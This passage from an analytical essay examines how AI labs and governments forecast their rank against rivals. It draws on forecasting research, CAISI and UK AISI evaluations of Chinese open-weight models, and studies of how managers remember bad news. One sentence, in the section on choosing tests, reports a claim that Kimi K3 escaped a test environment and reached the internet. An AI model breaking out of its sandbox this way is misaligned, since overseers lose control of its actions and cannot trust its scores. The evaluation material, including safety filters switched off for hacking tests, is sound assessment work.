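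The city never built that line, but it did build a shortened version of another, for £776 million against a budget of £545 million. London's Crossrail railway, which Collins's *The outside view* lists as another user of the method, cost almost £19 billion against a budget of £14.8 billion. These overruns show that a reference class doesn't protect against a project that goes worse than nearly all the others in it. They don't prove that the method failed, because the budgets might have been even less realistic without it.

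Broader evaluations have had mixed results. Jordy Batselier and Mario Vanhoucke (2016) compared forecasting methods on 56 completed projects and found that reference class forecasting predicted both cost and duration better than the standard methods. The gain depended on how similar the past projects were to the one being forecast. Tim Neerup Themsen (2019) followed the budgeting of a large public project in Denmark and found that reference class forecasting did not produce an accurate estimate.

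Better statistics also can't remove the incentives that distort project budgets. Some promoters publish a cost estimate they know is too low because it helps them win approval, and a contractor who hears that the budget has grown may find ways to spend the extra money. An AI company's public forecast that it will lead can similarly help it win over investors. The outside view can correct what its managers believe, but they may still choose to publish the inflated forecast.

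These studies are about overestimation, since railways don't compete to finish first. None tested whether a company's view of its rank became more accurate.

### Forecasting tournaments and intelligence analysts

Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, traces the modern study of expert forecasts to the 1980s, when the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that eminent analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the Cold War was going. Those analysts were judging relative standing, but the forecasts Tetlock later scored were mostly about events and trends. He collected forecasts from 284 experts over about two decades, and simple rules that extended recent trends were more accurate than the experts.

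IARPA, the research arm of the US intelligence agencies, ran a tournament from 2011 to 2015 in which teams gave probability forecasts on hundreds of questions about world events. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project. According to *Superforecasting* (2015), by Tetlock and Dan Gardner, the team beat the official comparison group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second.

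The outside view accounts for only part of the team's success. The team also picked out its best forecasters, had them work together and gave their forecasts more weight. It then moved its combined forecasts further from 50%, because the average forecast of people who each have only part of the information tends to be too cautious. That made the forecasts more confident, the opposite of what a correction for overconfidence does.

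Welton Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Developing Expert Political Judgment*, isolated the effect of training by comparing forecasters whom the project had randomly assigned to take or not take a short course. The course taught several techniques, including looking for comparison classes. Over four years, the trained forecasters' Brier scores were 6% to 11% better than those of the untrained. That would improve a score of 0.20 to about 0.18 or 0.19, a small gain from a course that took less than an hour. Because the techniques were taught together, the experiment doesn't show how much the comparison classes contributed. Forecasters who mentioned comparison classes in their explanations tended to be more accurate, but they may just have been more careful.

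This is better evidence than the agencies have for most of their structured techniques, because Chang and colleagues checked the forecasts against events and had a comparison group. It supports training people to look for base rates, but the questions were about events such as whether a government would fall or a treaty would pass. The forecasters were rarely asked to rank their own organization, and they were volunteers whose careers did not depend on the answers.

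The outside view can also make forecasts worse. David Mandel and Alan Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of Forecasts in Strategic Intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports. The analysts distinguished very well between events that would happen and events that wouldn't, and their stated probabilities were close to the real frequencies. Their errors were mostly underconfidence, especially on hard questions and on those that mattered most for policy. Mandel and Barnes improved the forecasts by making them more extreme, so pulling them toward a class average would have made them less accurate.

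The Canadian result comes from one part of one government, so other agencies may well be overconfident. An agency can find out only by scoring its own forecasts, and it also needs those scores to estimate r.

### When the trend breaks

Kahneman and Tversky noted that weather forecasters set accurate ranges for the next day's temperature because they see the same patterns repeatedly and soon learn what followed. AI forecasters have less chance to learn this way because the patterns in AI have changed.

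Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, who have outstanding records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, but assuming that whatever they expected in six months would take six to 18 would have worked quite well.

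Todd's own forecasts are the most instructive because they went wrong in a way the outside view makes likely. In early 2025, AI had been improving faster for a few months, and Todd couldn't tell whether this would last, so many of the forecasts fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. This is much like applying the formula with an r of 0.5. Todd expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

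This caution can make a forecast too low, as scores on Epoch AI's index show. The best score rose by about 6 points a year before companies began releasing models trained to reason at length, and by about 14 a year afterward. Someone who started from OpenAI's o1, which scored 142.7 in December 2024, and assumed the average of the two rates would have forecast about 157 for June 2026. The best score that month was 162.5.

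Kahneman and Tversky anticipated the complaint that their method would almost never predict an exceptional outcome. They replied that a fallible forecaster can correctly predict a few exceptions only by wrongly predicting many others. That is a fair answer for a publisher with hundreds of books, but it helps less when one exception changes everything that comes after it.

But some forecasts of AI progress have been accurate or too fast, so the record doesn't show that forecasters should always bet on acceleration. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scored a survey in which the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Forecasters did worse on a cybersecurity test, where AI beat the median forecast by 20 percentage points. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, predicted very fast progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who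 helped write it, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that AI had moved at about 65% of the pace its numbers predicted. They later raised this to about 75%.

### Progress and rank are different forecasts

All of these forecasts were about how good AI would become. A developer can badly misjudge that and still be right about its rank. If it expects both itself and its rival to gain 10 points in a year, and both gain 14, its forecast of the gap is still right. But if it notices that its own progress has sped up and assumes that its rival's hasn't, it will overrate its lead by four points. Moore and Healy's theory predicts that developers will make this mistake after surprisingly good results. Todd found that company leaders forecast AI progress better than almost anyone, but they could still have been poor judges of which company would come first.

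A lead of a given number of points lasts less time when progress is faster. At 6 points a year, a rival needs six months to close a three-point gap, but at 14 points a year it needs less than three months. A leader that assumes its head start in months is unchanged will therefore overestimate its safety when progress speeds up, even if it knows the gap in points.

Scored forecasts of rank are much harder to find. The State of AI Report's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* predicted that a Chinese lab would overtake the American ones on a major leaderboard, and gave Arena and Artificial Analysis as examples. Each year's report grades the previous year's predictions, which most forecasters don't do. In late October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score on Artificial Analysis' index, 58, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, had 46. But the prediction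 didn't include a probability, so its final grade can't show whether the forecasters were overconfident.

The base rate for countries would have suggested that a Chinese lead was unlikely, since an American company was first on Epoch AI's index at the start of every month from April 2023 to August 2026. That record doesn't rule one out. If something has never happened in a reference class, it is probably uncommon, but its probability is otherwise hard to estimate. In July 2026, an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K3, reached a level that OpenAI had passed about four months before, a gap small enough that one unusual release could close it.

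Prediction markets could supply a better record. On sites such as Polymarket, people bet on which company will have the top-rated model at the end of a month, and the prices work as probabilities. Anyone could calculate Brier scores from them, though nobody seems to have published any. Many of these bets depend on Arena, a leaderboard on which people choose between two answers without knowing which models wrote them. In August 2025, OpenAI's price in one such market fell steeply on the day it released GPT-5, even though the model extended OpenAI's lead on Epoch AI's index by 2.5 points.

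A forecast of which company will lead has to name its measure, because different measures can put different companies first. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists Anthropic first on Arena in March 2026, with a score of 1,503, and OpenAI fourth, with 1,481. OpenAI led on Epoch AI's index throughout that month. The two companies' models were almost level on Arena, where a 22-point gap means the higher-rated model wins about 53% of direct comparisons.

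A forecast should also name the version of the index it uses. Artificial Analysis revised its index three times in less than a week in September 2026, as TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı* reported, and one of those versions had OpenAI and Anthropic tied at 53. A manager who had forecast first place for either company could have claimed to be right.

A lab could easily build its own record. Each month, several managers would separately give the probability that each company will be first on a named version of an index in three and six months, with the probabilities adding up to 100%. Someone outside the product teams would keep the forecasts and compare their Brier scores with those of a simple rule that always gives the current leader 64% and divides the rest among the challengers. After a year or two, the lab would know whether inside knowledge helps its managers judge their rank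 better than the rule does and, if so, roughly how much weight to give their optimism.

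## Shared third-party evaluations of AI systems

In a third-party evaluation, an organization that developed none of the AI systems tests all of them. A lab can score forecasts of its rank only if someone else decides which model is best. The evaluation also gives the lab new information about its rival, which a premortem can't do and a red team usually can't. Like a net assessment, it can raise a lab's confidence as well as lower it.

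The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ranks models and also estimates capability lag, which is how long after the leader a follower reaches the same level of measured capability.

### From test scores to months

CAISI's method has five steps:

1. Give every model the same tasks.
2. Keep some of the tasks secret. Models learn from huge amounts of online text, so a developer can train on a published test's answers, by accident or on purpose.
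3. Give every model the same tools and budget. CAISI caps the number of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, because a model with more tokens can try more approaches.
4. Fit a single capability score to all of a model's results.
5. Find the rival's model that had about the same score, and count the months between the two release dates.

The fourth step uses item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. CAISI uses the simplest version, which has one parameter for each task:

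p = σ(θ − δ)

Here p is the chance that a model solves a task, θ is the model's capability and δ is the task's difficulty. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. When θ equals δ, the model solves the task half the time. Neither θ nor δ can be observed directly, so a computer searches for the values that best fit the recorded successes and failures.

With this method, CAISI can compare models evaluated on different tests, as long as the tests overlap enough. The method assumes that capability is a single quantity, so a better model has better odds on every task. Real models are stronger at some tasks than others, so the score, like a student's overall grade, summarizes performance without describing what the model can do.

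Only differences between scores are meaningful, because adding 5 to every θ and every δ would leave all the probabilities unchanged. CAISI therefore scales the scores so that a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro: two months or eight

The Chinese company DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April 2026 as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. On May 1, CAISI (2026) published two estimates of its capability. On the tests DeepSeek had chosen to report, V4 Pro was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. On CAISI's tests, however, it was about as capable as GPT-5, which was eight months old.

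The table shows six of CAISI's nine tests, with GPT-5.5 as the strongest American model in the comparison.

| Test | Tasks | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 | Public | 96% | 96% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Public | 90% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | Public | 74% | 81% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | Mostly hidden | 46% | 79% |
| PortBench (translating programs) | Hidden | 44% | 78% |
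| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | Public | 32% | 71% |

The two models tied on PUMaC, a high-school mathematics contest, but were more than 30 points apart on both hidden tests. Leaked answers can't fully explain these results, though, because the largest gap was on a public hacking test that DeepSeek's report didn't include.

CAISI reran GPQA-Diamond to check its own setup and got the score that DeepSeek had reported, which is evidence that DeepSeek had not made up its numbers. The two estimates differ mainly because they are based on different tests.

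The fitted scores were 800 for V4 Pro and 1,260 for GPT-5.5, a gap of 460 points:

ratio of the odds = 10^(460 ÷ 400) ≈ 14

If V4 Pro solves a task half the time (odds of 1 to 1), GPT-5.5's odds are 14 to 1, so it solves the task about 93% of the time. Each score has a margin of error of 28 points, so the true odds ratio is probably between 11 and 18.

A developer can look level with its rivals without reporting a false number if it reports mostly easy tests. On a task that V4 Pro solves 97% of the time, multiplying the odds of success by fourteen raises the success rate only to 99.8%.

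The two-month figure is CAISI's reading of DeepSeek's data, so contrasting it with CAISI's own estimate of eight months makes the company look more boastful than it was. DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), puts the model three to six months behind the frontier in reasoning. If CAISI's estimate is right, the company overestimated its relative position by two to five months. CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* treats DeepSeek's figure as broadly consistent with estimates of a seven-month American lead.

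CAISI compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, an American model with a similar score, and found that V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven tests.

### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

On June 16, 2026, another Chinese company, Z.ai, released the open-weight model GLM-5.2. Z.ai said the model's coding ability was between Claude Opus 4.7's and Opus 4.8's, which would have made it nearly level with the best public models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that its overall capability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and that it matched Opus 4.6, which was four months older, in hacking.

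Z.ai's claim was only about coding, so the fairest check is CAISI's hidden coding test, PortBench. GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Opus 4.8 61%. Opus 4.6 had already scored 60% in May. GLM-5.2 also scored slightly lower than DeepSeek V4 Pro, though the difference is within the margin of error.

GLM-5.2 beat Opus 4.8 on two of three mathematics tests. For those, CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai supplied, which told the model how to lay out its answer. Without it, GLM-5.2 scored 5% to 10% lower. The wording of a prompt can therefore matter more than the difference between competing models, and here CAISI used the wording that favored the developer.

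A month later, Moonshot announced Kimi K3. The model ranked first for front-end coding on the voting site Arena and tied OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the site's general text ranking, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* reports that it also ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index.

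CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) then tested K3 together and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) a week after the launch. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. On 41 tasks that involved exploiting flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, K3 never gained the ability to run its own code, the most serious outcome, while the best models did so on 20.

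This test was narrower than the earlier ones because it covered only hacking. K3's overall hacking score came from a single set of tasks, so its margin of error was unusually wide. GLM-5.2 scored 24% on those tasks, after scoring 21% in CAISI's report two weeks earlier. This suggests that differences of a few points don't mean much, but K3's gap was far larger.

K3 could still be near the frontier on other work. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs, may explain why K3 was so weak at hacking. A model trained that way might pick up common skills better than rare ones. A lab would overrate K3's hacking if it looked only at Arena, and might underrate its coding if it looked only at the government test.

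### Why estimates of the lag disagree

Others have also published lags for the same models. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by yaroslavvb, uses the Artificial Analysis index to find the earliest closed model with the same score as each open one. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares models on 70 short hacking tasks and on longer simulated attacks. The table gives each model's lag in months.

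| Measure | DeepSeek V4 Pro (April) | GLM-5.2 (June) |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index, by yaroslavvb | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| Short hacking tasks, by UK AISI | 5 | 4 |
| Simulated network attack, by UK AISI | More than 7 | Just under 7 |
| Overall capability, by CAISI | 8 | 6 |

The measures also show different trends. The gap seems to be growing on the Artificial Analysis index, where the second model to come out was further behind than the first, but shrinking on the other three measures. Some of the improvement from eight months to six may come from changes to CAISI's tests. Between its two reports, CAISI added a hacking test and stopped listing ARC-AGI-2, on which DeepSeek had done badly.

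Some of the disagreement comes from whether test questions are public or private. *How far behind are open models*, by the team behind the coding test WeirdML, uses results from 17 tests to measure how long open models took to pass scores, such as 40%, that closed models had already passed. The lag was four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. The team suspects that developers of open models train on public test questions or tune their models to do well on them.

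There are other possible explanations. Testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, whose setup can make a model perform slightly worse, and this affects private tests most. Also, all the reasoning tests in the collection were private, so the private tests may measure something open models are worse at.

The measured gap between open and closed models also depends on what is tested. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for Epoch AI, compared hacking scores and found that the best open model, GLM-5.3, matched closed models from six to seven months earlier. On its general index, Epoch AI had found an average lag of four months since January. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) also estimated a lag of about four months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. Mozilla campaigns for open software,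 but its estimate is close to Epoch AI's general figure.

The lowest recent figure comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which counts the days since a closed model first reached an open model's score on the Artificial Analysis index. On December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days (about three months) behind, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind. These lags between open and closed models can be read as estimates of the gap between China and the United States only because the best open models are Chinese. The comparison would miss a better Chinese model that its developer kept closed.

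Some of the most quoted figures are percentages, which are harder to interpret. Stanford's AI Index put the best American model 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one on Arena in March 2026. The top score was 1,503, so the gap was about 40 points, which means people preferred the American model's answer about 56% of the time. The percentage means little because Arena's scale has no natural zero. Adding 1,000 points to every score would reduce the percentage to 1.6% without changing how good the models are.

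Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap between US and Chinese AI at a record low of 6% in June, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run China Daily, put it at about 3%. Even if the leader is improving just as fast, gaps between test scores also shrink when the tests become too easy, as V4 Pro's near-perfect mathematics scores show.

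All the lags in months give the age of the American model that a Chinese model has just matched, which may be a poor guide to how long it will take to match today's best. UK AISI found that GLM-5.2 matched models from February at hacking. In April, however, GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever measured. An American official who read "four months behind" in June could not have concluded from it that China would match Mythos in August.

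The best estimate of a lab's or government's standing depends on the decision it will inform. The hacking lag is more useful for deciding how quickly to protect power stations from hackers, while Arena is more useful for deciding what to charge for a chatbot. Officials can also choose the figure that suits their argument, quoting eight months to make the United States look far ahead or 2.7% to seek money to catch up.

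### Choosing the tests in advance

A developer that chooses which tests to report after seeing the scores can produce almost any ranking. Moonshot published results for Kimi K3 on 35 tests. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) counts 12 on which K3 beat Claude Fable 5. If Moonshot had published only those 12, K3 would have looked better than Fable 5 at everything.

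CAISI says it committed to its tests before it saw DeepSeek's results. This prevents it from choosing tests based on the results within one evaluation, but outsiders have to take its word for this because it didn't publish the list beforehand. CAISI can also change the list before the next evaluation, and it has good reason to, since a test that every model passes no longer distinguishes between them. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes the 2023 frontier using tests that included simple multiple-choice questions. Publishing each new list before the next models come out would let CAISI keep its tests current without being able to favor anyone.

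Public leaderboards are easier to game. In April 2025 Meta took second place on Arena with a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model tuned for conversation, but released a different version to the public. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that Meta had privately tried 27 variants on Arena before the launch.

Trying many variants and publishing the best score inflates the result even if the variants are equally good. Suppose luck typically moves each variant's score up or down by 10 points. The highest of 27 scores will be about 20 points too high on average, which is half the gap that Stanford reported between the United States and China. The inflated score may also mislead the developer's own managers, who see the same score as everyone else.

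A model can also cheat without its developer's help. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, cites a report that Kimi K3 escaped from a test environment in August and reached the internet. A model that gets online during a test could look up the answers, so testers have to check how it reached its score.

### A judge from one side

CAISI belongs to the United States, one of the two competitors. Its parent agency, NIST, describes it as part of an effort to "secure and advance American leadership in AI". A Chinese official therefore has reason to distrust its figures, as does an American who suspects that the government wants good news.

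Outsiders can check some of these results, since anyone with enough computing power can download V4 Pro or GLM-5.2 and repeat the public tests. CAISI has also published results that favor Chinese models, including that DeepSeek's prices are lower and that none of the publicly known attacks CAISI tried managed to hijack GLM-5.2. The WeirdML team, which doesn't work for a government, found a longer lag on private tests than CAISI found for V4 Pro.

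Nobody outside CAISI can repeat the PortBench evaluation, which CAISI wrote, runs and scores. If CAISI published the tasks so that others could check them, developers could train their models on them. The best available check is for several groups to keep separate hidden tests and compare results. A bias in one group's tasks would then show up as a difference between its results and the others'.

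Some testing choices probably favor American models slightly. For the July tests, CAISI had versions of the American models with some of their safety filters switched off, so they wouldn't refuse to hack. British testers acknowledge they didn't try to get the most out of the open models and so may have slightly underrated them.

"Equal budgets" is also ambiguous, since it can mean equal tokens or equal money. UK AISI gave every model the same number of tokens for its simulated attack, which cost about $85 for Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 for V4 Pro. For $85, V4 Pro could have used about 70 times as many tokens. The extra tokens might not have helped much, because GLM-5.2 kept up with Opus 4.6 for 11 steps and then got stuck. Still, a hacker with a fixed amount of money would care more about an equal-cost comparison.

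Political control over what CAISI publishes is harder to correct for than any of these. In June 2026, the Trump administration told CAISI to pause its public reports, according to a Wall Street Journal story described in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Senator Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let CAISI keep publishing (Budd, 2026). He noted that an executive order had just directed the Treasury and two security agencies to create a classified process for testing models' hacking ability.

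CAISI published its reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in July, so the pause either ended or didn't cover Chinese models. But its reports had become narrower. In December 2025, CAISI measured how closely Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking followed Chinese government talking points, and Khanna complained in August that it no longer published such results. If a government releases only the results it likes, the public will get the wrong impression even if every published figure is accurate.

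Testing with another country helps, because a partner can object to a slanted test or publish its own results. The British institute also has almost six times CAISI's funding, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. But Britain is a close American ally, and the international network of AI safety institutes that governments set up in 2024 doesn't include China. For a test that both sides could trust, American and Chinese institutes might each write a set of hidden tasks and run every model on both sets. If the models ranked in the same order on both, neither government could easily blame the test.

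### Models that outsiders can't test

An evaluation compares the models that testers can get, and companies often finish a model months before they release it. If two labs wait for different lengths of time, the lag between releases differs from the lag between the labs:

true lag = measured lag + leader's delay − follower's delay

Outsiders rarely know how long a company held a model back before releasing it, so they can misjudge how far one company is behind another. Suppose a Chinese company releases a model that matches one an American company released eight months earlier. If the American company had held its model back for three months and the Chinese company for one, the Chinese company is ten months behind. If the delays were reversed, it is six months behind.

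CAISI also has more access to American models than to Chinese ones. It can test restricted American models because the companies cooperate with it, but it has to wait for Chinese companies to release theirs. Its May comparison covered only public models, while its July report included Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given only to selected organizations. Comparing America's restricted models with China's public ones will tend to overstate the American lead.

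A lab's managers can make the same mistake by comparing their unreleased model with a rival's published one. An outside evaluation at least compares released models with each other. The managers could use it to judge the gap at the last release, then make a separate guess, with a wide range, about what each side has built since.

### Whether anyone changed their mind

Very little evidence suggests that these results have changed what a developer or government believes about its standing. Before CAISI published anything about V4 Pro, DeepSeek had acknowledged a lag of three to six months, and neither DeepSeek nor Z.ai seems to have publicly accepted CAISI's estimate. Musk's concession in July that Anthropic was ahead matched an outside index, but he may have been reacting to Anthropic's new models.

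In Washington, public rankings seem to have had at least as much effect as government tests. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Kimi K3's success revived efforts within the administration to restrict Chinese open models. Three days later, the British and American testers published their much less flattering results. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then said the testers' report showed that the United States still led, though he would have been expected to say that whatever the results.

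Khanna's letter in August cited the same test to show that K3's safeguards were weak. It put the gap at three to six months, based on news coverage and experts, instead of using CAISI's figure of six or eight. That may have been reasonable, because K3 was newer than the models for which CAISI had estimated an overall lag. In November, a joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and another House committee described Chinese models as having "near-frontier performance". That phrase would fit a lag of three months or eight, so we can't tell from it whether the tests changed anyone's view.

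CAISI's tests of American models don't appear to have had much influence either. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested one of Anthropic's models days before the government imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable, but that its findings had little effect on the decision. Senior officials and business leaders with access to the president had more influence on it.

In 2025, UK AISI found that open models were six to ten months behind in hacking. In 2026 it lowered this estimate to four to seven months and warned that defenders had less time to prepare. The testers changed the estimate because the models had changed, so this is better described as updating a judgment than as correcting an inflated one. It still shows that a government body will publish a less reassuring estimate when its own tests produce one.

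An inexpensive survey could test whether evaluations correct overplacement. Before the next evaluation report comes out, researchers could ask officials and lab managers how many months ahead of or behind their rivals they think they are, then ask again a month after they read it. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

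## What managers do when shown how they compare with rivals

An outside test can show that a developer ranks third, but its managers' view of their standing changes only if they look at the result, give it proper weight and still remember it when they next make a forecast. Even then, they may not act on it. There is little evidence on how AI developers respond to such results, but economists have studied what salon owners, store managers and students do after learning how they compare with others.

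### Owners who hadn't looked

*The Value of Competitor Information* (Kim, 2020) describes a field experiment with 3,218 nail salons in New York, Los Angeles, Chicago and the San Francisco Bay Area. Kim chose nail salons because nearly all of them sell a regular manicure, and anyone can learn a rival's price for one in a phone call of less than a minute.

The review site Yelp sent canvassers to every salon on an ordinary marketing visit. About half the salons, chosen at random, also got a postcard comparing their manicure price with those of their nine nearest competitors, listed by name. Before handing over the postcard, the canvassers asked who the salon's main competitors were and what they charged. Some 46% of salons couldn't name their main competitors, and 58% couldn't say what those competitors charged. Salons with a rival close by did only somewhat better.

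In interviews at 25 other salons, managers told Kim they had no use for competitors' prices because they already knew them. When Kim asked for the prices, most couldn't give them precisely, and one manager realized it had been about ten years since the last check. This is a form of overprecision, since the managers were sure of outdated information.

Kim then offered free price information to salons that hadn't received the postcard. Some got the offer straight away, while others first had to name their nearest competitor and guess its price. In early results from about half of these salons, those that guessed first were more likely to accept. Kim concludes in the published version of *The Value of Competitor Information* (2025) that inattention may explain why so many owners didn't know their rivals' prices.

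Managers can be just as poorly informed about their own firms. Nicholas Bloom and John Van Reenen scored manufacturers on their management practices and found that managers' own ratings of how well their firms were run matched those scores only weakly. The ratings were therefore a poor guide to which firms were well run, though the weak match doesn't show that they were too high.

### What the postcard changed

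The postcard was a very simple benchmark report, and Kim could measure its effect by comparing salons that received one with salons that did not. In the months after the visit, 17.3% of the salons without a postcard had changed their prices, and the share was three percentage points higher among salons with one. Salons that had been cheaper than their nearest competitor tended to raise their prices, and more expensive ones tended to cut them. The salons whose prices were most out of line with their quality responded most. A mere reminder to think about prices would have given owners less reason to move toward their neighbors' prices.

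Yelp users also looked up and called the salons that received postcards about 15% more often. That suggests the new prices attracted customers, but Kim's 2020 paper had no sales figures, and some of those customers may have come from nearby salons.

About four in five salons that received a postcard kept their old price. Some were probably right to, because their price already suited their quality, so it isn't clear how many ignored useful information.

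Price also doesn't measure how good a business is compared with its rivals. An owner who learns that her salon is the cheapest in the area hasn't learned that it is worse than the others. The experiment therefore shows that managers can overlook easily available facts about rivals and that some will act on those facts when given them, but it doesn't show that the facts correct overplacement.

### How much weight people give to bad news

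Someone who does look at a ranking still has to decide how much it means. Bayes' rule gives the right answer for a person who cares only about accuracy:

new odds = old odds × how many times likelier the result is if the belief is true

Suppose a developer thinks it has a 50% chance of being ahead of its rival, or odds of 1 to 1. If the better developer wins an outside test 75% of the time, a win is three times as likely if the developer is ahead as if it is behind. One win should therefore raise its odds to 3 to 1, or 75%, and one loss instead should lower them to 1 to 3, or 25%. Five wins and five losses cancel out and leave it at 50%.

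In *Managing Self-Confidence*, Markus Möbius and colleagues tested how people update beliefs about their own ability. People changed their beliefs too little overall, and they gave good news more weight than bad. Both errors were much smaller in a version of the experiment that didn't involve the participants' egos.

Small errors of this kind add up. Suppose the developer gives each win 80% of the weight it deserves and each loss only 40%. After five wins and five losses, its odds are:

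3^(0.8 × 5 − 0.4 × 5) = 3² = 9

The developer is now 90% sure that it is ahead, although its record doesn't support that. The weights are invented, but they show how a developer could read every result and still become more overconfident.

Other researchers have not consistently found this preference for good news. In *The Dynamics of Motivated Beliefs*, Zimmermann (2019) found that students, like Möbius's participants, changed their beliefs too little, but saw only weak signs that they favored good news soon after receiving it. In *Belief updating*, Kai Barron tested good and bad news that affected only how much money people would get. Zimmermann lists an earlier version of this study among several that found no preference for good news.

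The disagreement affects the design of a report comparing a developer with its rivals. The report has to be more convincing if managers dismiss bad news as they read it, but if they accept the news and later forget it, they need a reminder.

### Bad news fades within a month

Zimmermann's main experiment supports the second explanation. Students in Bonn took a short intelligence test, and Zimmermann put them in groups of ten. The students then learned whether they had beaten three randomly chosen members of their group. Two students with the same rank could get opposite news by chance, so Zimmermann could separate the effect of the news from the effect of ability.

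The students estimated the probability that they were in the top half of their group before and after they got the news. Some gave the second estimate in the same session and others a month later. The table shows the average change in percentage points. Good news means a student had beaten at least two of the three.

| | Same session | A month later |
|---|---|---|
| Good news | +11 | +11 |
| Bad news | −14 | −4 |

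The students took bad news seriously at first, but a month later it had lost almost three-quarters of its effect, while good news had kept its full effect.

Zimmermann asked another group to recall, after a month, how many of the three they had beaten. Of those who had received good news, 91% answered correctly, compared with 50% of those who had received bad news. Nearly all of them had remembered their result correctly about 20 minutes after hearing it. Those who had received bad news tended to remember it as better than it was.

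Forgetting results can distort a developer's judgment as much as misreading them. If the developer with five wins and five losses weighed every result correctly but remembered wins and losses at these rates, it would later recall about 4.5 wins and 2.5 losses. Unless it allowed for the forgotten results, it would again be about 90% sure that it was ahead.

Zimmermann also found two ways to reduce the problem. Some students were told, just after getting their news, that they would judge their rank again in a month and that their pay would depend on accuracy. Bad news had a significantly larger effect on these students' later estimates. Paying students much more for correct recall also improved their memory of bad news, so they had not forgotten it completely.

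### Store managers who saw their rank every quarter

*Persistent Overconfidence and Biased Memory* (Huffman, Raymond and Shvets, 2022) studies store managers, who get much more practice at judging their rank than students who take one test. Their employer, a chain of food and beverage stores, ranks them against each other every quarter on profits, sales growth, customer service and a regional manager's review. Profits are measured against a target that accounts for the store's location and other features. The typical bonus is about 22% of base pay, and the best fifth of managers earn almost three times the bonus of the worst fifth.

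Every quarter, each manager receives a table with everyone's rank in the first column and discusses the results with a senior manager. A report could hardly show relative standing more clearly.

Late in 2015, Huffman and colleagues asked 239 managers which fifth of the ranking they would finish in that quarter, and offered about $22 for a correct answer. A third of the managers predicted the top fifth and only about a tenth predicted the bottom fifth. Of all the managers, 47% finished lower than they had predicted, 17% finished higher, and 35% were right. From 2008 to 2015, predicting that each manager would repeat the previous quarter's result would have been right about as often.

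These misses don't prove that the managers were biased. If most people have had mildly encouraging results, nearly all of them can reasonably think the top fifth is slightly more likely than any other. Huffman and colleagues therefore used a statistical model to estimate each manager's most likely fifth from the previous eight quarters, and compared it with the manager's prediction. Of the 77 managers with long enough records, a small sample, 48% predicted a better result than the model did and 21% a worse one. A simpler comparison, with the fifth in which each manager had finished most often, gave a similar result (43% and 25%).

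Experience didn't make managers' predictions more accurate. Those with at least two years in the job predicted the right fifth of the rankings 35% of the time, compared with 36% for newer managers. If the problem were only that new managers overrate themselves, years of rankings should have made the experienced ones more accurate.

Huffman and colleagues also asked the managers to recall their rank from the second quarter, which they had learned roughly two months earlier. The managers could not look it up, and they earned $1.50 for an answer within ten places of their actual rank. Only about a fifth came that close. Another 56% remembered a better rank than they had achieved, and 24% remembered a worse one. On average, managers remembered finishing more than 30 places higher than they had.

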